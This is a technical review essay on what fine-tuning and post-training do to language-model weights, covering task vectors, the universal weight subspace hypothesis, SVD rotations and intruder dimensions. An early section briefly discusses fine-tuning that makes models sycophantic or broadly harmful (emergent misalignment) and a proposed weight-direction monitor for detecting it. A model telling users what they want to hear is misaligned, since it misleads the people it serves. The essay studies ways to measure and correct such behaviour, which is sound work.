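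Fine-tunes of the same base model mostly avoid this problem because they inherit the base's ordering. Even so, different fine-tunes of BERT on a single task are often not linearly connected, while those of RoBERTa, which was pre-trained for much longer on more data, tend to be.

Among models fine-tuned from the same base model, position in weight space carries information about training. *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Fine-tuned Language Models* reports that models fine-tuned on the same dataset form a tight cluster, and those fine-tuned on different datasets for the same task form a looser one. In *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one image generator more than 60,000 times, each time to depict a different person. They fitted a subspace to the resulting weights and could create or edit identities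 by choosing new points in it.

Adapters do not always follow this pattern. *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026) found almost no similarity between adapters trained separately for GSM8K and SVAMP, two sets of maths word problems. Different random A matrices would explain this.

Contrastive weight steering gives the best evidence that a direction in weight space can have a definite meaning. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, starts with two small fine-tunes of one model. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, one fine-tune would encourage it and the other would encourage the opposite. The method then subtracts one weight difference from the other:

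```
w = ΔW(sycophantic) − ΔW(opposite)
less sycophantic model = θ − k·w      (k > 0 sets the strength)
```

The subtraction should largely remove whatever both fine-tunes learned, such as the topics and format of the examples. A single task vector would still contain this shared information.

Weight steering often generalised further than activation steering, which adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. In situations unlike the training data, weight steering gave stronger control over behaviour before general abilities began to suffer. When fine-tuning for a task had made a model more sycophantic or too reluctant to refuse requests, weight steering also partly reversed these side effects while preserving the gains on the task.

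Changing the weights changed the behaviour, so this is stronger evidence than a cluster of similar models. But both fine-tunes started from the same weights, so there is no reason to expect w to work in a model with different initial weights.

The same work has preliminary evidence that an "evil" direction could be used to monitor fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples sometimes makes a model broadly harmful, which researchers call emergent misalignment. This may be detectable from the similarity between the fine-tuning update and the evil direction. However, *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* found that the subspaces that amplify safe behaviour also amplify useful behaviour. If harmful behaviour overlaps with other behaviour in the same way, an update could resemble the evil direction without making the model harmful.

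### The universal weight subspace hypothesis

In December 2025, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues made a much bolder claim in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, reporting that networks with the same architecture converge to shared subspaces "regardless of initialization, task, or domain". They examined more than 1,200 models. For each layer, they stacked the corresponding matrices from all the models, subtracted an average, and used the SVD to find the directions that account for most of the variation. They then described each model as a set of coefficients on these shared directions.

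In 500 adapters for Mistral-7B, most of the variation lay in 16 or fewer directions per layer. Storing about 500 Vision Transformers (transformers that classify images) in terms of such shared directions takes about a hundredth of the memory. Compressed versions of five other models, which were not used to find the directions, scored 87.8%, compared with 91.3% for the originals.

Whether this is evidence of universality depends on where the models came from.

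| Models | Number | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B adapters | 500 | One base model |
| Vision Transformers | about 500 | Mostly fine-tunes of published checkpoints, judging by their names |
| Stable Diffusion adapters | about 300 | One base model |
| GPT-2 | 177 | Mostly fine-tunes |
| Llama-3-8B | about 50 | Fine-tunes |
| Flan-T5 | 8 | Fine-tunes |
| StyleGAN2 image generators | 20 | Mostly independent |
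| 3D shape generators | 20 | Independent |
| ResNet-50 image classifiers | 9 | Independent |

Fewer than 50 of the models had independent starting points, and none of the experiments uses a set of independently trained language models. The fine-tunes are also less varied than one might expect from their number. About 120 of the roughly 200 GPT-2 models that Kaushik and colleagues list come from one user's GPT2SP series, which has versions for different software projects.

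Online commenters raised the issue of common ancestry within days of the paper's release. The objection is serious, and the method makes the problem worse. Kaushik and colleagues describe subtracting a single average vector per layer, which leaves the base model's weights in the data. Several hundred near-copies of a matrix will share its singular vectors regardless of what each copy has learned since. Subtracting the base model's weights first and analysing only the difference, ΔW, would avoid this.

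The Vision Transformer results also lack a useful comparison, which is to attach each fine-tune's last layer to the unmodified base model. The compressed models keep their original first and last layers, and the last layer is specific to the task. If the base model with these last layers also scored close to 88%, the shared directions would be adding almost nothing.

Shared initialization could also explain part of the Mistral result. Kaushik and colleagues analyse the A and B matrices separately rather than their product, ΔW, and acknowledge that many pairs give the same ΔW. The adapters have rank 16, so if all 500 started from the same random A, and A hardly changed during training, stacking the A matrices would give about 16 dominant directions even if the tasks had nothing in common.

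This can't fully explain the similarity, because B starts at zero. Adapters for nine unseen tasks, rebuilt using directions from 50 adapters, scored 55.8 on Rouge-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer. Using directions from 450 adapters raised the score to 72.3, compared with 73.7 for the original adapters. This suggests that adapters of the same base model share something that carries over to new tasks.

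### The models with independent starts

The paper's October 2026 revision includes a better test that uses nine ResNet-50 classifiers trained from scratch on datasets as different as holiday-style photographs, house numbers and radiology scans.

For each classifier, Kaushik and colleagues found shared directions using only the other models, then rebuilt the classifier from those directions. The rebuilt classifiers averaged 77.9% accuracy on five datasets, compared with 81.0% for the originals.

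The shared directions in ResNet-50, a convolutional network, are patterns within kernels, the small grids of weights that the network slides across an image. A 3 by 3 kernel has nine numbers, and the reported number of coefficients comes to fewer than two patterns per kernel. Random kernels would need eight of the nine possible patterns to retain the same 80% of the variation. This regularity is real, and it probably comes from the architecture together with the statistics of images. Early layers of convolutional networks are well known for learning similar edge detectors.

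Each model still has its own coefficients for every pair of input and output channels, so the experiment doesn't show that the models connect their channels in similar ways. Most of ResNet-50's other kernels are 1 by 1, so each is a single number that a one-dimensional basis reproduces exactly. The StyleGAN2 test also uses spatial kernels. A language model's matrices have no spatial kernels, so we can learn little about them from either result.

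The 3D generators are more relevant because they use ordinary matrices. After reconstruction, the average distance between their generated points and the true shape rose from 0.051 to 0.087. The method kept enough directions to cover 95% of the variation, and it fitted them using models that it then rebuilt. With enough directions, it would also rebuild unrelated matrices well, so the number of directions matters more than the quality of the reconstruction.

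### Null models, run and missing

Kaushik and colleagues ran one control on the Mistral adapters, rebuilding them from the directions outside the main subspace. Performance fell sharply, which confirms that the main directions matter more than the rest but doesn't explain why the adapters share them. One of their plots includes a reference curve for independent subspaces, but fine-tunes of the same base model were unlikely to be independent.

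*LoRASpace* (2026) uses a more informative null model, random adapters with the same singular values as the real ones. A pool of 48 adapters for FLAN-T5 needed only 70% as many dimensions as its random counterpart, but a pool of 48 for Llama 2 needed just as many, so the test detected no sharing there. The FLAN-T5 comparison does not isolate training data as the cause of the sharing. *Shared LoRA Subspaces for almost Strict Continual Learning* (2026) proposes a narrower hypothesis, that adapters of one pre-trained model share a subspace when their tasks are similar. This fits the evidence better than universality, though the Llama 2 result suggests that it won't hold for every collection.

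Nobody seems to have published the same analysis on language models that differ only in their initial weights. Pythia-160M would be suitable, since it comes in several versions with different random seeds. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) checked the released checkpoints and found that the versions meant to have different initial weights actually have the same ones as the original. The "full-seed" versions do start from different weights. A test would also have to match up the neurons first, because otherwise two models that compute the same function could appear unrelated.

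### From a shared subspace to shared knowledge

Independently trained language models could pass such a test without having learned the same things. For example, adding the sycophancy direction w to a model and subtracting it produce two models with opposite tendencies. Both models differ from the original only along w, so their changes lie in the same one-dimensional subspace, but the coefficients of w have opposite signs.

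Something similar happens with activations. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares 96 sparse autoencoders, a common tool for sparse dictionary learning, with different random seeds. Many individual directions rarely reappeared across seeds, but the subspaces they spanned did. Comparing only the subspaces would therefore hide that the autoencoders had divided the same space into different features. Kaushik and colleagues list the limited interpretability of their own shared directions as an open problem.

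## What does post-training do to singular values and singular vectors?

He and Cao followed the singular values and singular vectors of several open models from before post-training to after it.

### Singular values before and after

He and Cao sort a matrix's singular values from largest to smallest, before and after post-training, and divide:

```
ratio_i = σ_i(post-trained) / σ_i(base)
```

If post-training multiplied every singular value by the same factor, every ratio would equal that factor. The table gives the average ratios for the largest 90% of singular values, across all layers. DeepSeek distilled the reasoning models from its larger model R1.

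| Base model | Post-trained version | Query, key, value | Attention output (W_O) | Feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Instruct | 0.903–0.908 | 0.904 | 0.902 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Reasoning | 0.951–0.972 | 1.355 | 0.969–0.972 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Instruct | 0.904–0.910 | 0.906 | 0.902–0.903 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reasoning | 0.974–0.984 | 1.380 | 0.984–0.985 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruct | 0.995–0.996 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
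| Llama-3.1-8B | Reasoning | 0.990–1.004 | 1.411 | 0.999–1.004 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruct | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Reasoning | 0.986–0.994 | 1.395 | 0.991–0.992 |

The standard deviation of the ratios is below 0.02 for every type of matrix. For comparison, He and Cao divided the singular values of general-purpose Qwen2.5 models by those of Qwen2.5-Math models of the same size. Those ratios averaged 0.63 to 0.73, with standard deviations up to 0.17.

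"Near-uniform scaling" overstates the change in some of these rows. The singular values of the instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B barely moved, with ratios of 0.995 to 0.999. A matrix with no further training would be perfectly uniform, because its ratios would all be exactly 1.

The factor of 0.90 in the Qwen2.5-Math instruct models is a real change, and it is strangely similar across every type of matrix and both model sizes. Weight decay is an obvious possible explanation, since on its own it scales all singular values equally. If the learning rate times the decay strength, summed over training, came to about 0.105, weight decay alone would produce a factor of 0.90. He and Cao don't test this explanation. If it is right, the factor reflects a training setting and can't be used to infer what the model learned.

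The averages also leave out the smallest tenth of the singular values, where He and Cao mention "extreme amplification". Almost any update would cause this, because a singular value close to zero has little room to fall, and a tiny increase can multiply it many times over.

A month before the first version of He and Cao's paper appeared, *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) had already shown that post-training hardly changes the spectrum. It reported that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each changed the singular values of Llama-3.2-11B's first-layer query, key and value matrices by no more than about 0.005. Researchers had been describing the spectra of trained networks since at least 2018, so these are not the first clear regularities found in how weights develop.

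### Rotations on the two sides of a matrix

To compare directions, He and Cao compute two similarity matrices:

```
sim_U = U_baseᵀ U_post        sim_V = V_baseᵀ V_post
```

Each entry is the cosine of the angle between an old direction and a new one. If no direction had moved, both matrices would be the identity, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. He and Cao then multiply one of these matrices by the transpose of the other. The product is the identity if the left and right singular vectors have rotated in the same way, however far.

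They found that sim_U was clearly different from the identity but the product was close to it, which means that the input and output singular vectors had rotated together. Two separately pre-trained models matched much less well. The singular vectors with the largest singular values rotated least.

Combining the two patterns gives their model of post-training, where α is the scaling factor and Q is a rotation:

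```
W_post ≈ (U_base Q) (α Σ_base) (V_base Q)ᵀ
```

The substantial part of the claim is that the same Q appears on both sides. The columns of U for a square matrix are a complete set of perpendicular directions, and any two such sets in the same space are related by a rotation (or a rotation plus a reflection), even if they come from unrelated models. He and Cao's appendix proves that the matrix relating U_base to U_post is orthogonal, but this is already guaranteed for complete bases.

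He and Cao found this pattern in three models trained with reinforcement learning (AceMath-RL-Nemotron-7B, deepseek-math-7b-rl and Seed-X-PPO-7B), and in instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-2B and the medical model MediPhi. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for five passes over a small set of reasoning examples and found the pattern after every pass. The unembedding matrix was a partial exception because some of its directions did not rotate together.

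### Swapping parts between models

He and Cao also tested their model by editing weights. They replaced each post-trained model's singular values with those of its base model, multiplied by a rounded scaling factor. The factor was 0.9 for the small instruct model. For the reasoning model, it was 1.4 for W_O and 1.0 for everything else. As a control, they used the singular values of the general-purpose Qwen model.

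For the directions, they first broke the pairing by combining the new U with the old V. They then restored the pairing by rotating the old V in the way that U had rotated:

```
broken:    U_post Σ_post V_baseᵀ
restored:  U_post Σ_post (V_base U_baseᵀ U_post)ᵀ
```

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of harder competition problems, for the post-trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. In the last two rows, only the attention matrices were changed.

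| Edit | Instruct, GSM8K | Instruct, MATH-500 | Reasoning, GSM8K | Reasoning, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 65.5 | 62.9 | 32.7 |
| Scaled spectrum of its own base | 85.6 | 61.7 | 69.5 | 41.5 |
| Scaled spectrum of the other base | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairing broken | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairing restored | 84.5 | 66.2 | 61.5 | 30.9 |

The reasoning model's scores are low partly because each answer was limited to 1,024 tokens. Its MATH-500 answers averaged 912 tokens, so many must have been cut off. After the spectrum swap, its GSM8K score improved and its average answer shortened from 540 tokens to 427, so the score may have improved only because the model finished more answers.

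Restoration worked less well in the feed-forward matrices. One of the two versions lowered the instruct model's GSM8K score from 85.1% to 61.5%, and the same edit made the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model collapse. He and Cao edited attention and feed-forward matrices separately because errors from editing both could have accumulated and destroyed the model. So their equation is a decent approximation for a single matrix, but not accurate enough to rebuild a whole model.

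### What any small update would do

Post-training usually changes weights only slightly, so we need to know what an arbitrary small change would do to the SVD before treating the paired rotations as a law of post-training. The derivation below, which is not from He and Cao's paper, uses standard first-order perturbation theory. This keeps terms proportional to the update and drops smaller ones.

Let E be the update, and let E_ij = u_iᵀ E v_j, which measures how much the update sends from input direction j to output direction i. Consider how the i-th pair of singular vectors tilts towards the j-th pair, with a for the tilt on the output side and b for the tilt on the input side:

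```
before:   W v_i = σ_i u_i        Wᵀ u_i = σ_i v_i
after:    u_i' ≈ u_i + a u_j     v_i' ≈ v_i + b v_j
```

The new vectors must satisfy the same two equations with W + E in place of W. Comparing the parts along u_j and v_j gives:

```
σ_i a − σ_j b = E_ji
σ_i b − σ_j a = E_ij
```

Adding and subtracting these two lines gives:

```
a + b = (E_ji + E_ij) / (σ_i − σ_j)
a − b = (E_ji − E_ij) / (σ_i + σ_j)
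```

The rotation shared by the left and right singular vectors is divided by the gap between the two singular values, and the mismatch between their rotations is divided by the sum of those values. When the singular values are close together, the gap is tiny but the sum is not, so the left and right singular vectors rotate a long way and almost identically.

For example, suppose the singular values are 10 and 9.9, with E_ji = 0.02 and E_ij = 0.01. Then a + b = 0.03/0.1 = 0.3 and a − b = 0.01/19.9 ≈ 0.0005, so a ≈ 0.1503 and b ≈ 0.1497. The left and right singular vectors both turn by about 8.5 degrees, and their angles differ by less than 0.04 degrees, even though one of the two entries of the update is twice the other. If the singular values were 10 and 1, the same update would give a ≈ 0.0021 and b ≈ 0.0012. These angles no longer match well, but both are too small to notice.

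In a large matrix, most neighbouring singular values are nearly equal. If 1,536 singular values lie between 0 and 10, for example, neighbouring values are on average only 0.0065 apart. The gaps are usually widest among the largest values, which would explain why He and Cao saw the least rotation there.

Large rotations among near-ties don't mean that the matrix has changed much. Suppose the directions belonging to 10 and 9.9 rotated by a full 45 degrees on both sides. In the original directions, the matrix would go from

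```
| 10   0   |          | 9.95  0.05 |
| 0    9.9 |    to    | 0.05  9.95 |
```

(up to the sign of the 0.05s). No entry changes by more than 0.05, which is half a percent of the larger singular value. The individual singular vectors are unstable here, but the plane they span is stable.

The signs of singular vectors are also arbitrary. Reversing both u_i and v_i leaves the matrix unchanged, and software can return either version. Unless someone matches the signs first, a measure of how far sim_U is from the identity will count these flips as rotation. Because u_i and v_i flip together, the flips too look like coordinated movement.

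Perturbation theory also predicts that the singular values will hardly change. To first order, the i-th singular value changes only by E_ii. A 1,536 by 1,536 update has about 2.4 million entries in these coordinates, of which 1,536 lie on the diagonal. If the update is random, about 0.07% of its squared size changes the singular values, and the rest changes the singular vectors.

So even a meaningless update should produce a stable spectrum and paired rotations if it is small. This would also explain why the pattern is so widespread and why it is present after the first pass of fine-tuning. He and Cao found that the reinforcement-learning models were even more consistent than the others, and concluded that the two kinds of training have essentially the same effects on weights. But the mismatch between the two sides is proportional to the size of the update, so the reinforcement-learning models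 may just have changed less.

### The missing random update

He and Cao compared post-trained models with a separately pre-trained model, but they did not report a comparison with the relevant null model, a random update of equal size. That comparison would first remove any uniform shrinkage, like the 0.90, then add to each base matrix a random matrix with the same overall size as the real ΔW and compute the same ratios and similarity matrices. A stricter version would keep the singular values of ΔW and randomise only its directions.

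If the random updates gave the same heatmaps, the paired rotations would show only that post-training makes small changes. Much better pairing in the real updates than in the random ones would mean that post-training does more than make small changes.

There is a sharper way to tell these apart. He and Cao's equation implies:

```
U_baseᵀ W_post V_base ≈ α Q Σ_base Qᵀ
```

The right-hand side is symmetric, so for a square matrix the equation predicts that E_ij = E_ji throughout the update. In a random update, the symmetric part would make up only about half of the squared size. If it made up 90% in real updates, measured in these coordinates, He and Cao would have found a real law about what post-training learns. If it made up about 50%, their equation would miss about half of what post-training had done, but would still fit W_post well because ΔW is such a small part of W_post.

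The editing experiments are not a substitute for this test. Replacing the singular values with α times those of the base model hardly changes the matrix, since the two sets were already nearly equal, so it is unsurprising that the model still works. The control changes the matrix far more, because the other model's singular values are about a third smaller on average and differently distributed. The smaller scale alone would roughly halve the attention scores, since the query and key matrices multiply each other. The 0% could therefore be due to the smaller scale rather than the different shape of the spectrum. Rescaling the other spectrum to the same average would have separated the two effects.

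Breaking the pairing would probably give 0% after a meaningless update too. Suppose an update raises the example's second singular value from 9.9 to 10.01, above the first. The two pairs of directions then swap places in the list. Combining the new U with the old V connects each of the two inputs to the wrong output, although the update changed almost nothing. Every matrix has hundreds of near-ties, and sign flips add more mismatches, so combining old and new this way badly scrambles the model.

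The restored matrix can be rewritten, for square matrices, to show what the edit changes:

```
post-trained:  (U_post Σ_post U_postᵀ) · (U_post V_postᵀ)
restored:      (U_post Σ_post U_postᵀ) · (U_base V_baseᵀ)
```

Only the second factor, called the orthogonal polar factor, differs. It is the matrix you get by setting every singular value to 1. Reordering pairs of singular vectors, or flipping the signs of both vectors in a pair, doesn't affect it. To first order, the update changes it only through the terms (E_ji − E_ij)/(σ_i + σ_j), so it hardly changes unless some singular values are very small.

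The edit discards part of the update, because it replaces E_ij and E_ji with a weighted average of the two. The instruct model's scores of 84.5% and 66.2% on the maths tests suggest that the discarded part was not essential for those tests, though its MMLU score fell from 48.0% to 41.3%. Interpreting these results would require knowing how the instruct model performs with the base model's original attention matrices. If it also scored about 84% on GSM8K, post-training's changes to attention would hardly matter for that test, and neither would their symmetry.

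### Does the scaling act as a temperature?

In a language model, temperature is a number that divides scores before the softmax. A higher temperature makes the resulting probabilities more even. He and Cao prove that multiplying the query and key matrices by α multiplies every attention score by α², which is the same as dividing by a temperature of 1/α². (The proof leaves out the constant bias terms that Qwen2.5 adds to its queries and keys.)

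The algebra is correct, but the effect is small. For the instruct version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the query and key ratios of 0.907 and 0.908 give a temperature of 1.21. If one position's attention score is 2 points higher than another's, its share of the attention between them falls from 88.1% to 83.9%. For the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B, the temperature is 1.009 and the share only falls to 87.9%. For Qwen2.5-14B, the temperature is 1.002. Instruction tuning hardly changes the temperature in two of the four instruct models, so temperature can't be an important part of how instruction tuning works in general.

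He and Cao looked for the effect by putting the base model's singular values back into post-trained models and measuring attention entropy, which is high when a head spreads its attention over many positions. Entropy barely changed in the Qwen models. He and Cao had decided beforehand that a large change would indicate a structural shift and that anything else could count as soft temperature modulation, so even no change would support the temperature account. A better test would be to predict how much entropy should rise or fall for a given α and compare that with the measured change.

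They also argue that the effects of uniform scaling accumulate over the layers and make the model's final predictions more or less confident. However, these models normalise the residual stream before each block and again before the unembedding. If every block's contribution shrinks by the same factor, much of the shrinkage should cancel at the next normalisation.

### The output matrix in reasoning models

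The large ratios for W_O need a separate explanation, because no small random update would produce ratios so far from 1. Multiplying W_O by 1.4 makes attention's contributions to the residual stream 1.4 times as large, while the feed-forward contributions stay about the same. It doesn't change the attention temperature in its own head, because W_O acts after that head's softmax.

He and Cao suggest that this concentrates the model's confidence on a few tokens, making the token that ends the answer less likely and the reasoning longer. Their spectrum swap gives weak evidence against this. In the two Qwen2.5-Math reasoning models, it raised the W_O factor slightly, to 1.4, but answers to GSM8K got 21% and 38% shorter. The swap also raised the other matrices' factors by a few percent, so the change in W_O may not be what shortened the answers.

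*Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?* (Shao and Wu, 2025), from a different line of work, had already singled out W_O. It measured the size of ΔW for each type of matrix in DeepSeek's distilled models. W_O changed most in every size from 7 to 70 billion parameters and second most in the 1.5-billion model. The analysis is independent but mostly covers the same models. The two findings also partly overlap, because multiplying a matrix by 1.4 creates a difference 0.4 times the size of the original.

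The relative changes of individual weights had two peaks in W_O, though, and one peak around zero in other matrices. Multiplying all of W_O by 1.4 would create one peak at +0.4, so something else must have happened to it as well.

Shao and Wu also copied matrices from the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model into its base model and, without further training, tested the hybrids on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition math problems.

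| Matrices taken from the reasoning model | AIME problems solved | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2,421 |
| W_O | 6 | 5,418 |
| Query, key and value | 0 | 2,058 |
| Feed-forward | 0 | 15,532 |
| All (the reasoning model) | 7 | 11,892 |

The feed-forward hybrid's long answers were repetitive nonsense. The W_O hybrid's answers more than doubled in length, and it solved four more problems. That is a small gain, and in models with 7 billion parameters or more, transplanting W_O made answers longer but no better.

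For the larger models, Shao and Wu instead trained W_O while freezing the query, key, value and feed-forward matrices. They also had to train the embeddings, the unembedding and the normalisation weights. In a 32-billion-parameter model, this matched full training on AIME (36.7%) and came close on MATH-500 (89.0% against 90.6%), but fell behind on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA (52.0% against 59.1%). When W_O was not trained, AIME accuracy was only 20.0%. These results show that changing W_O is enough for much of the gain. Another matrix might work as well, since no run trained one of similar size in its place.

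None of these results separates the effect of the 1.4 scaling from that of the change in directions. One way to test the scaling alone would be to multiply W_O by 1.4 in a base model and see whether its answers get longer. He and Cao propose this multiplication only as a possible starting point for training. It is also unclear whether the scaling is related to reasoning, since DeepSeek made all the models that show it and some detail of its training procedure could be responsible.

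### Do the rotations encode meaning?

He and Cao concluded that the rotations encode the meaning acquired in post-training, because changing the singular values had little effect, while disrupting the singular vectors made the model stop working. Jin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different edit. They fine-tuned models to play a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24, with jacks, queens and kings all counting as 10. They tested the models under rules in which these cards counted as 11, 12 and 13. Llama-3.2-11B's accuracy under the new rules peaked at 17.5% early in fine-tuning, then fell to 9.0%.

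Next, they restored the base model's singular vectors while keeping the fine-tuned singular values, which recovered much of the lost accuracy. Restoring only the singular vectors with the largest 20% of singular values, or only those in the first quarter of the layers, recovered 70–80% of the model's performance under the new rules. A later paper, *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), also found that restoring singular vectors changed performance much more than restoring singular values.

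There is a catch, which is that the singular values had hardly changed. If Σ_post is nearly the same as Σ_base, then

```
U_base Σ_post V_baseᵀ ≈ U_base Σ_base V_baseᵀ = W_base
```

and putting back all the base model's singular vectors amounts to undoing the fine-tuning. Naturally this removes what fine-tuning did. An SVD has only singular values and singular vectors, so if the first barely moved, the second must account for nearly all of ΔW. "Rotation encodes meaning" then says little more than that the change in the weights encodes the change in the model. Some of the rotation need not encode anything, because rotating the outputs of W_V and the inputs of W_O together leaves a head's function unchanged.

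Jin and colleagues offer a proof that training should favor such harmless rotations because they carry a smaller penalty than changes to singular values, but the proof compares the squared size of one change with the unsquared size of the other. When both are measured in the same way, both penalties grow with the square of the step size, and the supposed advantage disappears.

They also report that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning rotate the singular vectors in virtually the same way. The evidence is a curve of angles between the subspaces before and after training, which starts at 25–30 degrees and rises towards 90. But two unrelated random subspaces would give a curve like this too. If both have k dimensions in a space of n, with k at most half of n, the smallest angle θ between them is given approximately by:

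```
cos² θ = 4 (k/n) (1 − k/n)
```

The formula gives 25.4 degrees for Llama-3.2-11B's feed-forward up matrix (k = 4,096, n = 14,336) and exactly 30 degrees for its key and value matrices (k = 1,024, n = 4,096). The largest angles are near 90 degrees in both cases. A light fine-tune should leave most of the angles far smaller than this, so the comparison may be faulty. In any case, two curves that both match the null model are not evidence of a shared rotation.

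The partial restorations are more informative than the full ones because they show which layers contain the relevant changes. For Llama, restoring the early and late layers helped most with the new rules, while restoring the middle layers did the most harm to performance on the original game. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies the idea by adding a penalty for rotating the directions with the largest singular values. In models trained on mathematical reasoning, this gave a better balance between the trained task and other tasks than standard fine-tuning did. This is decent evidence that the top directions matter for abilities the model already had, but it doesn't identify what any of those directions means.

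### Does pre-training set a ceiling?

He and Cao also argue from their equation that pre-training sets an upper limit on what post-training can achieve. They reason that post-training only rotates the directions that pre-training built, so it can bring out abilities but can't exceed what those directions allow.

This doesn't follow, because the columns of U_base are a complete set of directions, and rotating a complete set can produce any other, including that of a model with entirely different abilities. The equation does restrict W_post by fixing its polar factor and, up to scale, its spectrum, but nobody has shown that a more capable model would need one of the matrices this excludes.

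The claim might still be true for other reasons. In the card game, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy under the changed rules from 9.0% to 15.4%, still below the earlier peak of 17.5%. Jin and colleagues take this to mean that reinforcement learning restores lost abilities rather than creating new ones. One game with a small rule change is not enough evidence to decide this. *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR*, a forum survey of research on reinforcement learning, lists ProRL as a likely counterargument, though the survey's author had not yet read the paper. According to ProRL's full title, prolonged reinforcement learning expands the reasoning boundaries of language models. Deciding between these views requires testing what models can do before and after long training, and examining the singular vectors of their weights can't replace such tests.

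## Do different kinds of fine-tuning leave different marks on the weights?

He and Cao conclude that distinct post-training methods have "essentially equivalent parametric effects". Their main study covers instruction tuning and distillation, both forms of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate given text. If the claim held for post-training in general, nobody could tell from ΔW which method a developer had used. But other researchers report differences between low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning, and between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

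### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for singular vectors that were not there before training. They take the ten output directions with the largest singular values in the fine-tuned matrix, and compare each one with every output direction of the original:

```
y_j is an intruder dimension if   max over i of |cos(y_j, u_i)| < ε
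```

Here y_j is a new direction, the u_i are the old ones, and ε is a threshold such as 0.5.

The old directions are a complete set, so any new direction is a mixture of them, but it can be mixed so evenly that it resembles none of them. Suppose a random 400 by 400 matrix has singular values between 0 and 2, and an update adds one direction of strength 5, spread evenly over the 400 old ones. This becomes the top singular vector, and its cosine with every old direction is below 0.1. If the update instead split the same total change (the sum of squared strengths) equally among 400 perpendicular directions, each would have a strength of only 0.25, and none would stand out. A rank-16 adapter has to put its whole change into at most 16 directions, while full fine-tuning can spread it over many more.

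In Llama-2-7B, Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruders in adapters with ranks up to at least 256, but not in a rank-2,048 adapter trained on maths. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had any, even with ε set between 0.6 and 0.9, which counts many more directions as new. *VeFA* (2025), which proposes a rival to LoRA, also found intruders in LoRA adapters on several text classification tasks. It adds that intruders can account for a large share of a layer's change even when the layer has only a moderate number of them.

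Models with more intruders tend to forget more, meaning they lose more of the abilities they had before fine-tuning. When Shuttleworth and colleagues varied RoBERTa's learning rate and training time, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting. In Llama-2-7B the correlation was 0.59. The number of intruders was not significantly correlated with accuracy on the new task in either model.

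Shrinking the strongest intruder in each matrix tests whether intruders cause forgetting. In one Llama-2-7B adapter, reducing these intruders to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the maths task by only 0.1%. Shrinking a neighbouring direction from pre-training made forgetting worse, but this is a weak control because it damages something the base model already had. Shrinking an equally large part of ΔW outside the intruders would have been a better comparison.

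Intruder dimensions can't be the only cause of forgetting, because fully fine-tuned models have none and usually forgot more than models trained with LoRA. LoRA led to more forgetting when RoBERTa learned six tasks in a row, with each new adapter adding its own intruder dimensions.

### When do intruders appear?

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, calculate how strong an update must be to create an intruder, using only the singular values of the original matrix. For a square matrix:

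```
φ(z) = average over i of  z / (z² − σᵢ²)
critical strength = 1 / φ(z₀),   with z₀ just above the largest singular value
```

For the random matrix above, the critical strength is about 1, or half the largest singular value. The calculation assumes that the update points in a random direction relative to the existing ones. An update along an existing top direction would strengthen that direction without creating an intruder.

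They tested the prediction on 18 adapters by scaling each one up and down and recording when intruders appeared. The predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one for 82% of layers. Guessing each adapter's median threshold for all its layers did about as well (83%), though that requires measuring the thresholds first. The formula was more useful for predicting which layers would have intruders at the adapter's normal strength. Given one layer with intruders and one without, it ranked them correctly 89% of the time on average.

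When models were trained with the same recipe and rank-256 adapters, the share of layers with intruders was 91% in Mistral-7B, 8–17% in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 0% in OLMo-2-7B. So an intruder is good evidence that someone used a low-rank adapter, but a model without intruders could still have been trained with one. Halving the learning rate for Mistral reduced the share from 91% to 27%, cut forgetting by about three quarters, and didn't hurt performance on the new task.

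Xie and Alanwar also ran a better-controlled test of forgetting. They doubled the strength of the Mistral adapter either only in layers above the critical strength or only in layers below it, and matched the total size of the change. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when they changed the layers above the critical strength, and to 39 when they changed the layers below it. The location of a change can therefore matter far more than its size. In Qwen and Llama, though, changing the layers above the critical strength did only about 1.5 times as much damage as changing those below it.

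They attribute the absence of intruders in full fine-tuning to how widely it spreads the change. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the change was spread over roughly 385 and 345 directions, and the strongest new direction was 100 to 200 times too weak to become an intruder. Spreading can't be the whole explanation, because splitting a change evenly among 385 directions weakens each one only by a factor of about 20. The full fine-tuning updates were probably also smaller, or lay mostly along existing top directions.

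### Does reinforcement learning change only a few weights?

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged, compared with only 6–15% after supervised fine-tuning.

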